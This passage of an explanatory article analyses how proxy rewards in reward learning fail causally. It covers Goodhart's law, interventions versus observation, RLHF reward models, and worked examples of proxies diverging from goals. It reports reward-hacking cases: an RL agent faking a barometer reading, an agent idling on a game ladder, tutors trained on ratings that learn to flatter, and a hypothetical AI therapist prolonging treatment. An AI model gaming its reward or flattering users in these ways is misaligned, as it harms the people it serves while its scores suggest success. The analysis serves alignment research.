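# Causal misspecification of proxy objectives in reward learning

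## Proxies, goals and causal graphs

The goal variable is the quantity that designers want an AI system to improve, such as a user's welfare or a patient's survival. It is usually too slow or too expensive to record for every action the system takes, so designers have the system optimise a proxy, which is a quantity they can record, such as clicks or star ratings. In reward learning, designers fit the proxy to human judgements instead of writing it down by hand. Causal misspecification occurs when the proxy predicts the goal variable in past data, but the changes that raise the proxy do not raise the goal variable.

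Training on a proxy changes the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions or answers. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to every possible prompt. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) treat the goal and the proxy, or metric, as functions that assign a number to every state s of the world, G(s) for the goal and M(s) for the metric. A decision-maker who lacks the information to act on G acts on M.

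The worry is older than machine learning. In July 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart presented a paper at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, later reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), on the troubles that followed when the British authorities changed their approach to monetary management in 1971. The paper became famous for its remark, as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, made a similar point, arguably earlier. In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended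 to monitor". One of his cases was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought test scores could well be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching, but lost this value when they became the aim of the teaching. Neither man gave a rule for telling which regularities will break, a task that requires knowing what causes what.

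### Seeing and setting

A barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle does not change the weather. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, uses this example to show a gap in ordinary probability theory. Ordinary conditioning represents both observing a reading of x and pushing the needle to x as the event "the reading is x", so it gives a storm the same probability in both cases.

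A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. Air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the weather, so arrows run from pressure to each of them, but no arrow runs between the two. Pressure is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables move together though neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Low pressure brings rain, which wets the pavement, so rain is the mediator. Stopping the rain would keep the pavement dry, but moving the barometer's needle would not change the weather, because the reading and the weather are separate effects of pressure.

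Pearl treats the arrows as mechanisms. Each variable is a function of its direct causes (its "parents", pa) and a random disturbance, X = f(pa, ε), and each function stays the same unless somebody alters it. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x. This removes all the arrows into X from the graph, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also describes. The other functions don't change, so an intervention can affect only the variables downstream of X. The joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor P(x | pa) for each variable, and intervening on X removes the factor for X.

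*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which one variable predicts another perfectly but has no effect on it. Let a common cause U equal 1 with probability p, and let X and Y both copy U. If X is observed to be 1, Y must also be 1, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. Setting X to 1 doesn't change U or Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p. If X were a proxy for Y, an optimiser able to set X could raise the proxy without affecting the goal.

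Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a noisy barometer with a button that sets the reading to high. High and low pressure are equally likely, the barometer shows the true pressure nine times in ten, and the weather follows the pressure nine times in ten, with high pressure bringing sun. If nobody has pressed the button, the probability of sun given a high reading is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After someone presses it, the probability of sun is 0.5, the same as without a barometer.

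### Why optimisation is an intervention

Optimising a proxy is an intervention rather than an observation. The correlation between proxy and goal was observed in data produced by an earlier way of choosing actions. Training replaces that way of choosing with a new policy, and what matters then is what that policy causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between a proxy M and a target V in some reference distribution does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. The paper adds that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse. It concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the interventions it will guide.

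Some uses of a proxy are close to observation. If someone picks the days with high readings from a year of undisturbed barometer records, those days will mostly be sunny, because picking them does not change the readings. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of selection from intervention. Taking the best-scoring of a few answers from an unchanged language model is similar to picking days. Training the model on the score is different, because it can lead the model to produce answers with a combination of features that were rarely found together before training.

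Ashton built a small task around the barometer to test whether standard reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error on a numerical reward, would get this right. The learner is a dog that wants to leave its Scottish house for a walk. It earns 8 points for going out in the sun without its coat and 4 for wearing the coat in the rain, and it loses 8 for either mismatch. It can see the barometer but not the pressure, and it may wait (for a small penalty), press the button, or leave with or without the coat. Leaving without the coat after a high reading earns 5.12 points on average if the dog hasn't touched the barometer, but 0 if it produced the reading by pressing the button.

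When pressure varied independently from one period to the next, the algorithm A2C learned in all ten training runs to wait for a high reading, with a mean reward of 4.15. The algorithm DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button and walk out without a coat, with a mean reward of 2.05. Ashton hypothesizes that this is because DQN learns from a store of past experiences that omits the preceding action, so it can't distinguish pleasant walks after genuine high readings from wet walks after readings produced by the button. A2C learns only from the policy it is currently following. The experiment covers only one toy problem with default settings. Still, DQN valued a reading it had set as if it had only observed it, even though it was free to act on its environment throughout.

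### Learning a reward from comparisons

Proxy objectives for language models usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune a model on answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, the developers optimise the fine-tuned model to score well on the reward model.

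Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, and the annotator preferred this answer. It was correct, longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these qualities led the annotator to choose it.

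The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

When A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change these chances, because the formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). Developers fit the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They then train the policy to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one from the fine-tuning stage. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but does not correct errors in the reward.

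Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw the labelling process as a causal graph. Arrows run from the prompt and the two answers to the rewards that a person privately assigns, and from those rewards to the label. An answer is thus like a treatment in a medical trial, with the label as the outcome. A reward model then has to predict the effects of interventions, such as what the person would have chosen if an answer had been more concise.

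### From welfare to the learned reward

Designers seldom want preference labels for their own sake, so the graph can be extended backwards to include the causes of the labels. Designers hope that a user's welfare shapes the user's judgement, that the judgement determines the recorded label, and that the labels determine the learned reward. Each link can fail while the others hold.

The link from welfare to judgement fails when people sincerely approve of something that does them no good. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments, with a total of 1,604 participants, that compared AI advice endorsing the user's side of a personal conflict with advice that did not. Participants rated the flattering advice about 9% higher in quality. Those who received it were less willing to apologise or otherwise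 repair the relationship, by 28% when the conflict was hypothetical and by 10% when they discussed one of their own. A stated intention to apologise is only a rough indicator of welfare, but it fell while the ratings rose, and random assignment rules out the possibility that different sorts of people sought out flattery.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), approval varied with little visible change in the outcome, a milder failure than the one Cheng and colleagues found. The assistant that best resisted pressure to abandon correct answers received lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three, but there was no significant difference in the quality of participants' final writing. The two deliberately sycophantic assistants did not outscore the baseline, which was already quite sycophantic.

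*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the link from judgement to label. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. An annotation form that requires a choice can produce both kinds of answer. Annotators may also interpret the question differently. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure measures how much the labels depend on which annotators are counted, not whether the remaining labels are right. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that many comparisons probably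 do reflect stable preferences, especially when the responses clearly differ in quality.

Even sound labels can yield a bad reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Suppose informative answers tend to be both better and longer. Informativeness is then a confounder of length and quality, and a reward model may come to use length as a sign of quality. Optimisation against that reward model produces longer answers that are no better. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses the fault as a sum,

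r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that earned reward in the preference data, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. Take α = 0.6. An answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 scores 0.56, while a worse answer with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9 scores 0.66. As long as q and s rise together the reward ranks answers well, and it starts to fail when a policy finds answers that are high in s alone.

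Repairing one link does not repair the others. Even a flawless reward model fitted to the ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected would score flattery highly, because the participants rated it highly.

### Causal misspecification and identification

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification broadly, as any failure of the proxy reward to preserve the ordering of outcomes under the true objective. Causal misspecification is narrower. The proxy M does predict the goal V in the data, but for some lever A, moving it from a to a′ raises the proxy and not the goal:

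E[M | do(A = a′)] > E[M | do(A = a)], while E[V | do(A = a′)] ≤ E[V | do(A = a)].

The barometer's button is such a lever. A machine that raised the air pressure itself would not be, because it would bring the sun as well as raise the reading. Whether a proxy fails therefore depends on which levers the optimiser has, and the same proxy may serve well for an optimiser with different ones. A proxy and a goal can also be linked in ways other than through a common cause. An action can even improve a measure that is correlated with better outcomes and still harm the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

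Whether data can reveal the fault depends on identification, which means that unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine the causal quantity of interest. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a graph of two variables, weather and barometer reading. Daily records show that the two are dependent, but an arrow in either direction fits the records equally well, however many years they cover. Moving the needle and watching whether the weather changes reveals the arrow's direction.

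An agent can sometimes work out the effect of an action without an experiment. Suppose Ashton's dog kept a log of undisturbed readings and the weather, along with the pressure. Given the causal graph, it could calculate the effect of the button without pressing it. It would take the chance of sun at each level of pressure and weight it by how often that level occurs, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Without the pressure column or any assumption about the graph's arrows, the same log is consistent with both 0.5 and 0.82.

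Preference data have this kind of limit even when everything else goes well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. Comparisons can therefore identify how much better one answer to a prompt is than another, but not whether either is good.

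## Drawing the causal links between proxy and goal

To draw a causal graph for a proxy, a designer needs the levers (what the optimiser can change), the proxy, the goal, and any variables between them. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz attributes every failure of a proxy to a mistake about which arrows exist, what function an arrow stands for, or how the random disturbances are distributed. The designer works out the arrows first, because estimating the size of an effect requires knowing what affects what. For instance, amyloid plaques accompany Alzheimer's disease, and drug developers targeted them as a suspected cause. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help the patient.

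### Listing the levers

The essay *Constructing Goodhart* uses an old story about Soviet nail factories. The authorities judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In a simplified graph, the economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. The number of machines affects value only through the number of nails, so a manager can safely use the nail count to decide how many machines to run. The shape of the mould affects both the number of nails and their size. A smaller mould raises the count but makes each nail worse, so the count is a bad guide to choosing moulds.

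For any proxy, following the arrows forward from each lever shows whether they lead to the proxy, the goal or both, and whether each effect is positive or negative. A route that runs against any arrow can produce a correlation, but not an effect of the lever. A lever that raises both the proxy and the goal is useful, one that raises only the proxy wastes effort, and one that raises the proxy but lowers the goal does harm.

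Training a language model can change many properties of its answers, including length, tone, formatting, apparent confidence, agreement with the user and correctness. A designer who lists only the properties that the system ought to change will miss the ones that cause problems.

*Constructing Goodhart* also gives two conditions under which a proxy is safe for every lever at once. The proxy must be a bottleneck, with every path from the levers to the goal passing through it, and more of the proxy must be better for the goal. Nail count is not a bottleneck because size and strength lie on parallel paths.

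Parallel paths do not always cause harm straight away. If a factory starts with a mould that makes nails too large to use, a smaller mould improves both their number and their size. But people tend to make such improvements early, and after that the factory can make more nails only by giving up some size or strength, which economists call Pareto optimality. Even then, a higher count may help for a while if the factory was making too few nails. A reader's comment under the essay gives a numerical example of this trade-off. Let the goal be x + y, where x² + y² cannot exceed 2. The best choice is x = y = 1, which gives a total of 2. Someone who can measure only x and maximises it ends up with x = √2 and y = 0, for a total of about 1.41.

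### Common causes and effects of the goal

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a programming example of a proxy and a goal with a common cause. Careful development tends to produce both correct code and unit tests, which are short programs that check parts of a larger program, so the presence of tests predicts correctness. But a language model told to add tests can write passing tests without doing the careful work that usually accompanies them, and the code is then no more correct than before.

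A proxy can also be an effect of the goal, as an exam score is an effect of learning. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Manheim and Garrabrant's work, states that if the goal causes the proxy, or a third variable causes both, then raising the proxy by a mechanism that does not involve the goal will not raise the goal. Its example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height is correlated with skill at basketball, and starts practising basketball.

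The direction of the causal arrow between proxy and goal can be hard to guess. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Perhaps skilled engineers contribute more, or perhaps contributing makes people more skilled. Applicants who learn of the screening and contribute more will become better engineers only in the second case. Miller and colleagues call people's responses to the screening improvement if they raise true skill on average, and gaming if they do not.

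It would be easy to conclude that a proxy which is only an effect of the goal must invite gaming. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample, in which a feature X causes the goal Y, Y causes a second feature Z, and the decision-maker scores people on Z alone. People may change X, Z or both, and they weigh a higher score against the cost of the changes. Changing X by a and Z by b costs

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²),

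where the costs satisfy C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The coefficient C₁₂ is negative if working on X makes Z cheaper to raise. When the score is simply Z, the best response is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁, and Y changes by −C₁₂.

Suppose C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 2 and C₁₂ = −1. People then raise X and Z by 1 each, and the goal rises by 1. If C₁₂ = +1 instead, they raise Z by 1 but lower X by 1, and the goal falls by 1. With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0, they raise only Z, and the goal does not change. The graph and the scoring rule are identical in all three cases, so a designer needs to know how hard the variables are to change as well as what they affect. For example, an exam is a good target for students if studying is the easiest way to pass it, but a bad one if copying is easier.

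Miller and colleagues also prove that designing good incentives is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure. Anyone with a procedure that reliably found scoring rules that lead people to improve could use it to work out the causal graph. A designer who succeeds has therefore relied on causal knowledge, perhaps without writing it down.

### Where the intervention lands

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal failures by the variable on which the decision-maker acts.

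In a shared cause intervention, the decision-maker sets a common cause of the goal and the metric. Suppose pupils take two tests whose scores are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, pupils will differ less in this skill, and their score on one test will predict their score on the other less well. The overall outcome may well be better, but the metric becomes less useful for deciding what to do next.

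In an intermediary intervention, the goal affects the metric through an intermediate variable, and the decision-maker sets that variable. The metric can then rise without any change in the goal. The contractors in Campbell's Texarkana case did something like this by giving pupils answers they would normally have had to work out themselves.

The third case is metric manipulation, in which the decision-maker sets the metric and affects nothing else. A teacher who alters the recorded grades does this, and the dog that pressed the button on Ashton's barometer did too. An AI system that can influence its own evaluator could manipulate its metric in the same way.

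Each of these failures can occur even when the causal graph is correct. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be accurate, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind and make its predictions wrong there.

Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), classify the causal structures that link a proxy to a goal. They distinguish the classic case of a confounding factor, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each structure contains a true goal, a proxy metric, the covariates from which a model learns, and any hidden variables. They conclude that a model that learns without accounting for the structure can make the proxy and the goal diverge. Including the covariates makes the classification suitable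 for learned proxies, because a reward model can compute its score only from the features it receives.

### Proxies that cause the goal

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that optimizing a proxy can lead to the worst possible outcome even when the proxy really does cause the goal. The paper begins with an assistant that watches a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to her terminal goal of health, which she wants for its own sake. An assistant that mistakes the means for the end will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

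The mathematical example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and the agent can stay or try to reach the instrumental goal. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. Each step at the instrumental goal gives a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

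The proxy goes wrong by mixing the reward r of a state with its value V. A state's value includes the rewards that a good policy can expect to collect after reaching it, measured relative to the policy's long-run average. If V is set to 0 for the common state, it is about 97 for the instrumental goal and 99 for the terminal goal. The instrumental goal has a high value because the payment of 100 comes one step later. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from shifting and rescaling, it equals

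(1 − β)r + βV.

With β = 0.03, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94 per step. An agent that keeps moving on earns an average of only 1.00 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays at the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1 per step. If β is below about 0.02, moving on is still the best policy under the proxy.

Such a small error is enough because the terminal reward is rare. The agent can collect M only about once every 1/ε steps, so M adds roughly εM to the average reward per step. Conflation adds roughly βM at every step spent at the instrumental goal. Staying there is better once β exceeds about ε + 1/M, where 1/M accounts for the penalty of 1 per step. This threshold approaches zero as the terminal reward becomes larger and rarer.

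According to the theorem, for any minimum degree of conflation β*, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof assumes ε < β*/3 and M > 9/β*². These conditions are stricter than necessary, since for β* = 0.03 they require M above 10,000, but M = 100 was enough in the example above.

The instrumental goal fails the bottleneck test even though an agent can reach the terminal goal only by going through it. Once there, the agent can stay or move on, and staying raises the proxy while keeping the agent from the terminal goal. A graph with a separate variable for each time step includes this later choice, but a graph with a single arrow from means to end omits it.

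Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary reward learning can produce the error. Suppose people compare short clips of behaviour and judge each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. The standard method assumes they use the rewards alone. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, complete conflation produces the worst outcome whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

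In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and cut off any further reward.

Marklund and colleagues expect problems when states with high reward are hard to revisit but states with high value and low reward are easy to revisit. They give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. If the AI's learned reward gives credit for each short abstention, it could keep prompting them, since a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example,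 and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. Still, the ladder is evidence that the mechanism can operate without an exact mixture.

### A tutoring assistant

A constructed example shows how to get from a graph to a number. A company runs an AI tutor and wants students to learn. It cannot measure learning after every lesson, so it trains the tutor on the students' ratings. Let W be what a student learns in a lesson and R the rating, with

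W = U + q − 0.5f + noise,

R = U + 0.25q + f + noise.

U is the student's motivation, with variance 1. The tutor controls the quality of its explanations, q, and the amount of flattery, f. The two noise terms each have variance 0.25 and are independent of each other and of everything else. Motivation is a common cause of learning and ratings, and q and f each have an arrow to both. Good explanations raise learning a lot and ratings a little. Flattery raises ratings a lot and lowers learning, perhaps because flattered students stop checking their work.

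The company's logs come from an older tutor that fixed q and f at 0. In these logs, motivation is the only link between W and R, so their covariance is 1. Each has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Many analysts would take this as strong support for using the rating as a proxy.

The company now trains a tutor to maximise the expected rating minus a cost of effort, (q² + f²)/2. The part of this that depends on the levers is

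0.25q + f − (q² + f²)/2.

This expression is largest when each lever equals its effect on the rating, which means q = 0.25 and f = 1. The average rating rises by 0.25 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 ≈ 1.06. Average learning changes by 1 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25, so students learn less from the new tutor even though they rate it higher.

The calculation for learning has a general form. Suppose lever i raises the goal by wᵢ and the proxy by rᵢ for each unit of change, and that changing it by aᵢ costs aᵢ²/2. The optimiser sets aᵢ = rᵢ, so the goal changes by

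w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Each lever contributes the product of its effect on the goal and its effect on the proxy. Optimising the proxy helps the goal if these contributions add up to a positive number and harms it if the total is negative. For the tutor, explanations contribute 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 and flattery contributes −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the total is −0.25 and optimising the proxy harms the goal. If the penalty for using a lever is cᵢaᵢ²/2 instead, its contribution is divided by cᵢ, so levers with a smaller cᵢ count for more.

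The correlation in the logs is not part of this sum. That correlation depends on the variances of motivation and noise, while the result for learning depends on the effects and costs of the levers. The table shows what happens when one feature of the example changes at a time.

| Version of the example | Correlation in the logs | Change in rating | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.80 | +1.06 | −0.25 |
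| Noise variances cut to 0.01 | 0.99 | +1.06 | −0.25 |
| Noise variances raised to 4 | 0.20 | +1.06 | −0.25 |
| Explanations raise the rating by 0.75 per unit, not 0.25 | 0.80 | +1.56 | +0.25 |
| Flattery costs twice as much | 0.80 | +0.56 | 0 |
| Tutor cannot flatter | 0.80 | +0.06 | +0.25 |
| Tutor can also raise motivation, at a cost of m²/2 for a rise of m | 0.80 | +2.06 | +0.75 |

In the last version, the tutor raises every student's motivation by 1, which adds 1 to both learning and ratings. This outweighs the harm from flattery, but without the flattery, learning would rise by 1.25.

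Checking the correlation again after training would not reveal the problem. The new tutor gives every student the same q and f, which shifts all the ratings up and all the learning down without changing how the two vary from student to student, so the correlation is still 0.8. Suppose instead that another programme brought every student to the same high level of motivation, which is the shared cause intervention that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Learning and ratings would both go up, but their correlation would fall to zero because only the independent noise would remain.

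Any positive weight on the rating lowers learning, so the harm also does not depend on pushing the rating to extreme values. If the company halves the rating's weight relative to effort, the tutor chooses q = 0.125 and f = 0.5, and learning falls by 0.125.

Real effects are rarely linear, and a small change to a variable may help while a large one does harm. The sum of these effects is therefore a guide only to the first small steps of training, and has to be recalculated as the policy changes.

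### Correlation between effects

Economists reached the same sum by studying pay. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews models in which an employer cannot write a contract on a worker's total contribution and pays a bonus on some measure of performance instead. In one model the worker has two actions, each with an effect on the contribution and an effect on the measure, and the cost of effort has the same quadratic form as the tutor's. The most efficient bonus per unit of the measure is

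b = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / (r₁² + r₂²).

Gibbons also interprets this geometrically. The two effects on the contribution form one arrow on a plane, and the two effects on the measure form another. The bonus should be large when the arrows point in nearly the same direction and close to zero when they are at right angles. For the tutor, the angle is about 103 degrees and the formula gives b = −0.24, so the company would do better to give ratings no weight than to reward them.

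The review credits Baker (2000) with using this model to clear up confusion about what makes a good performance measure. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both, yet managers paid on earnings will neglect work that brings only long-term benefits. In Gibbons's words, a measure is valuable "if it induces valuable actions, not if it is highly correlated" with the contribution. The American retailer Sears once paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics could raise those profits by finding real faults or by misleading customers about imaginary ones, and some did the latter. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

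The correlation between actions' effects on the proxy and their effects on the true reward does matter. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies training a policy to imitate its own successful past attempts. When the designer defines success by a proxy, the gain in true reward at a given state, relative to the gain from a faithful definition of success, is the product of two factors. The first is how much more strongly the choice of action influences success under the proxy than under the faithful definition. The second is the correlation, across the policy's possible actions, between an action's advantage under the true reward and its advantage under the proxy, where advantage is how much better the action does than the policy's average from the same state. Only the correlation can be negative, so it determines whether the proxy helps or harms.

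We can calculate a similar figure for the tutor. If it made small random changes to q and f, independent of each other and equally variable, the correlation between their effects on learning and their effects on ratings would be −0.22, which is the cosine of the angle in Gibbons's model. This correlation is negative even though the correlation between learning and ratings across students is 0.8.

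In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. They call it reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive in a typical human way. In this simulator and three other realistic settings (controlling a pandemic, regulating blood glucose, and RLHF), optimising the proxy broke the correlation, and the true reward fell below the base policy's level.

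Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training includes a penalty for departing from the states and actions of the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be. This is consistent with the tutoring example because the penalty they recommend, the chi-squared divergence, becomes infinite if the new policy does things the base policy never did. The old tutor never varied its explanations or its flattery, so a new tutor trained with this penalty would have to keep both at 0. It would do no harm, but students would learn no more than before.

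## Telling a causal failure from other failures

A proxy can fail even when nobody has mistaken a correlation for a causal effect. Its measurements may be noisy, its highest scores may be mostly error, or it may leave out something that people value. These faults need different remedies. For example, averaging more ratings reduces noise but would not have stopped the tutor from learning to flatter its students.

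### Noise

The simplest model of a noisy proxy adds an independent error to the goal, M = G + ξ. High scores then come partly from quality and partly from luck. If both terms are normally distributed and the error averages zero, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the expected goal at a score of m as

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

With Var(G) = 1 and Var(ξ) = 0.25, an item that scores 2 above the mean is only 1.6 better on average, but items with higher scores are still better on average.

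Averaging n independent measurements divides the error variance by n. When some items have more ratings than others, a designer can also shrink each score towards the average, as the formula does. If one rater's error variance is 1, an answer that a single rater scores 2 above average has an expected quality of 1. An answer that four raters score 1.5 above average, on average, has an expected quality of 1.2, so it is the better choice.

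This kind of noise cannot explain a goal that falls as the score rises. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws*, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its verdicts. When the researchers picked the best of n answers according to a small model, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers departs from the old one. The gold score rises until d = α/2β and then falls. The paper attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Longer answers may be better within the range the model has seen, for instance, and no better beyond it.

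### Extreme values

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the model M = G + ξ but vary the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They select the items with the highest M. If the goal G and the error ξ are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the selected items shrinks very slowly as selection gets stricter. When the correlation across all items is 0.97, the correlation among the selected items remains substantial until fewer than about one item in 3,000 is selected.

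The result changes if the error follows a power law, under which huge values are much less rare. Let the goal be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the error's probability density fall as x^(−β), with β above 3. The average goal among the selected items rises at first, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the average without any selection. This happened in a computed example where proxy and goal had an overall correlation above 0.99. An item with goal value g that passes a high threshold m has an expected score of

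m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

which is higher for worse items. With m = 10 and β = 3.5, the worst items that pass score 16.7 on average and the best score 16.0. If goal and error both follow power laws, the heavier tail decides the outcome. The correlation among top items approaches 1 when the goal's tail is heavier, and becomes negative when the error's tail is heavier.

If the error is independent of the goal, selection can lose its earlier gains but cannot push the average goal value below its starting level. An item with goal value g passes the threshold m if its error ξ is at least m − g, so a higher g never makes passing less likely. An average that ends below its starting level is therefore a sign that the error depends on the goal, or that the optimiser did more than select.

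Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For jointly normal variables with mean zero, the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If a is greater than b, the goal rises without limit, even though its correlation with the proxy among top items fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

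They also construct a harmful case, in which the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Strong selection drives the goal to its minimum. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the threshold is 10, the average goal is about 0.01 when the error's density falls as x^(−3) and about 0.001 when it falls as x^(−4). The lighter tail lowers the goal more here, so a designer who knows only the tails cannot predict the outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse example, in which the goal falls without limit although the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal.

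Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that penalising a policy for its KL divergence from the original model can fail as a remedy when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy has probability c/t of producing an outcome with a proxy reward above t. This adds about c to the average proxy reward, but the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The policy can therefore get a huge proxy reward with almost no KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. A bounded reward prevents this. Rewards from the two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too.

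Another remedy is to stop optimizing the proxy early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. The rule worked in all their tests, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the environment.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of preference data. In their model, with n comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

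σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}),

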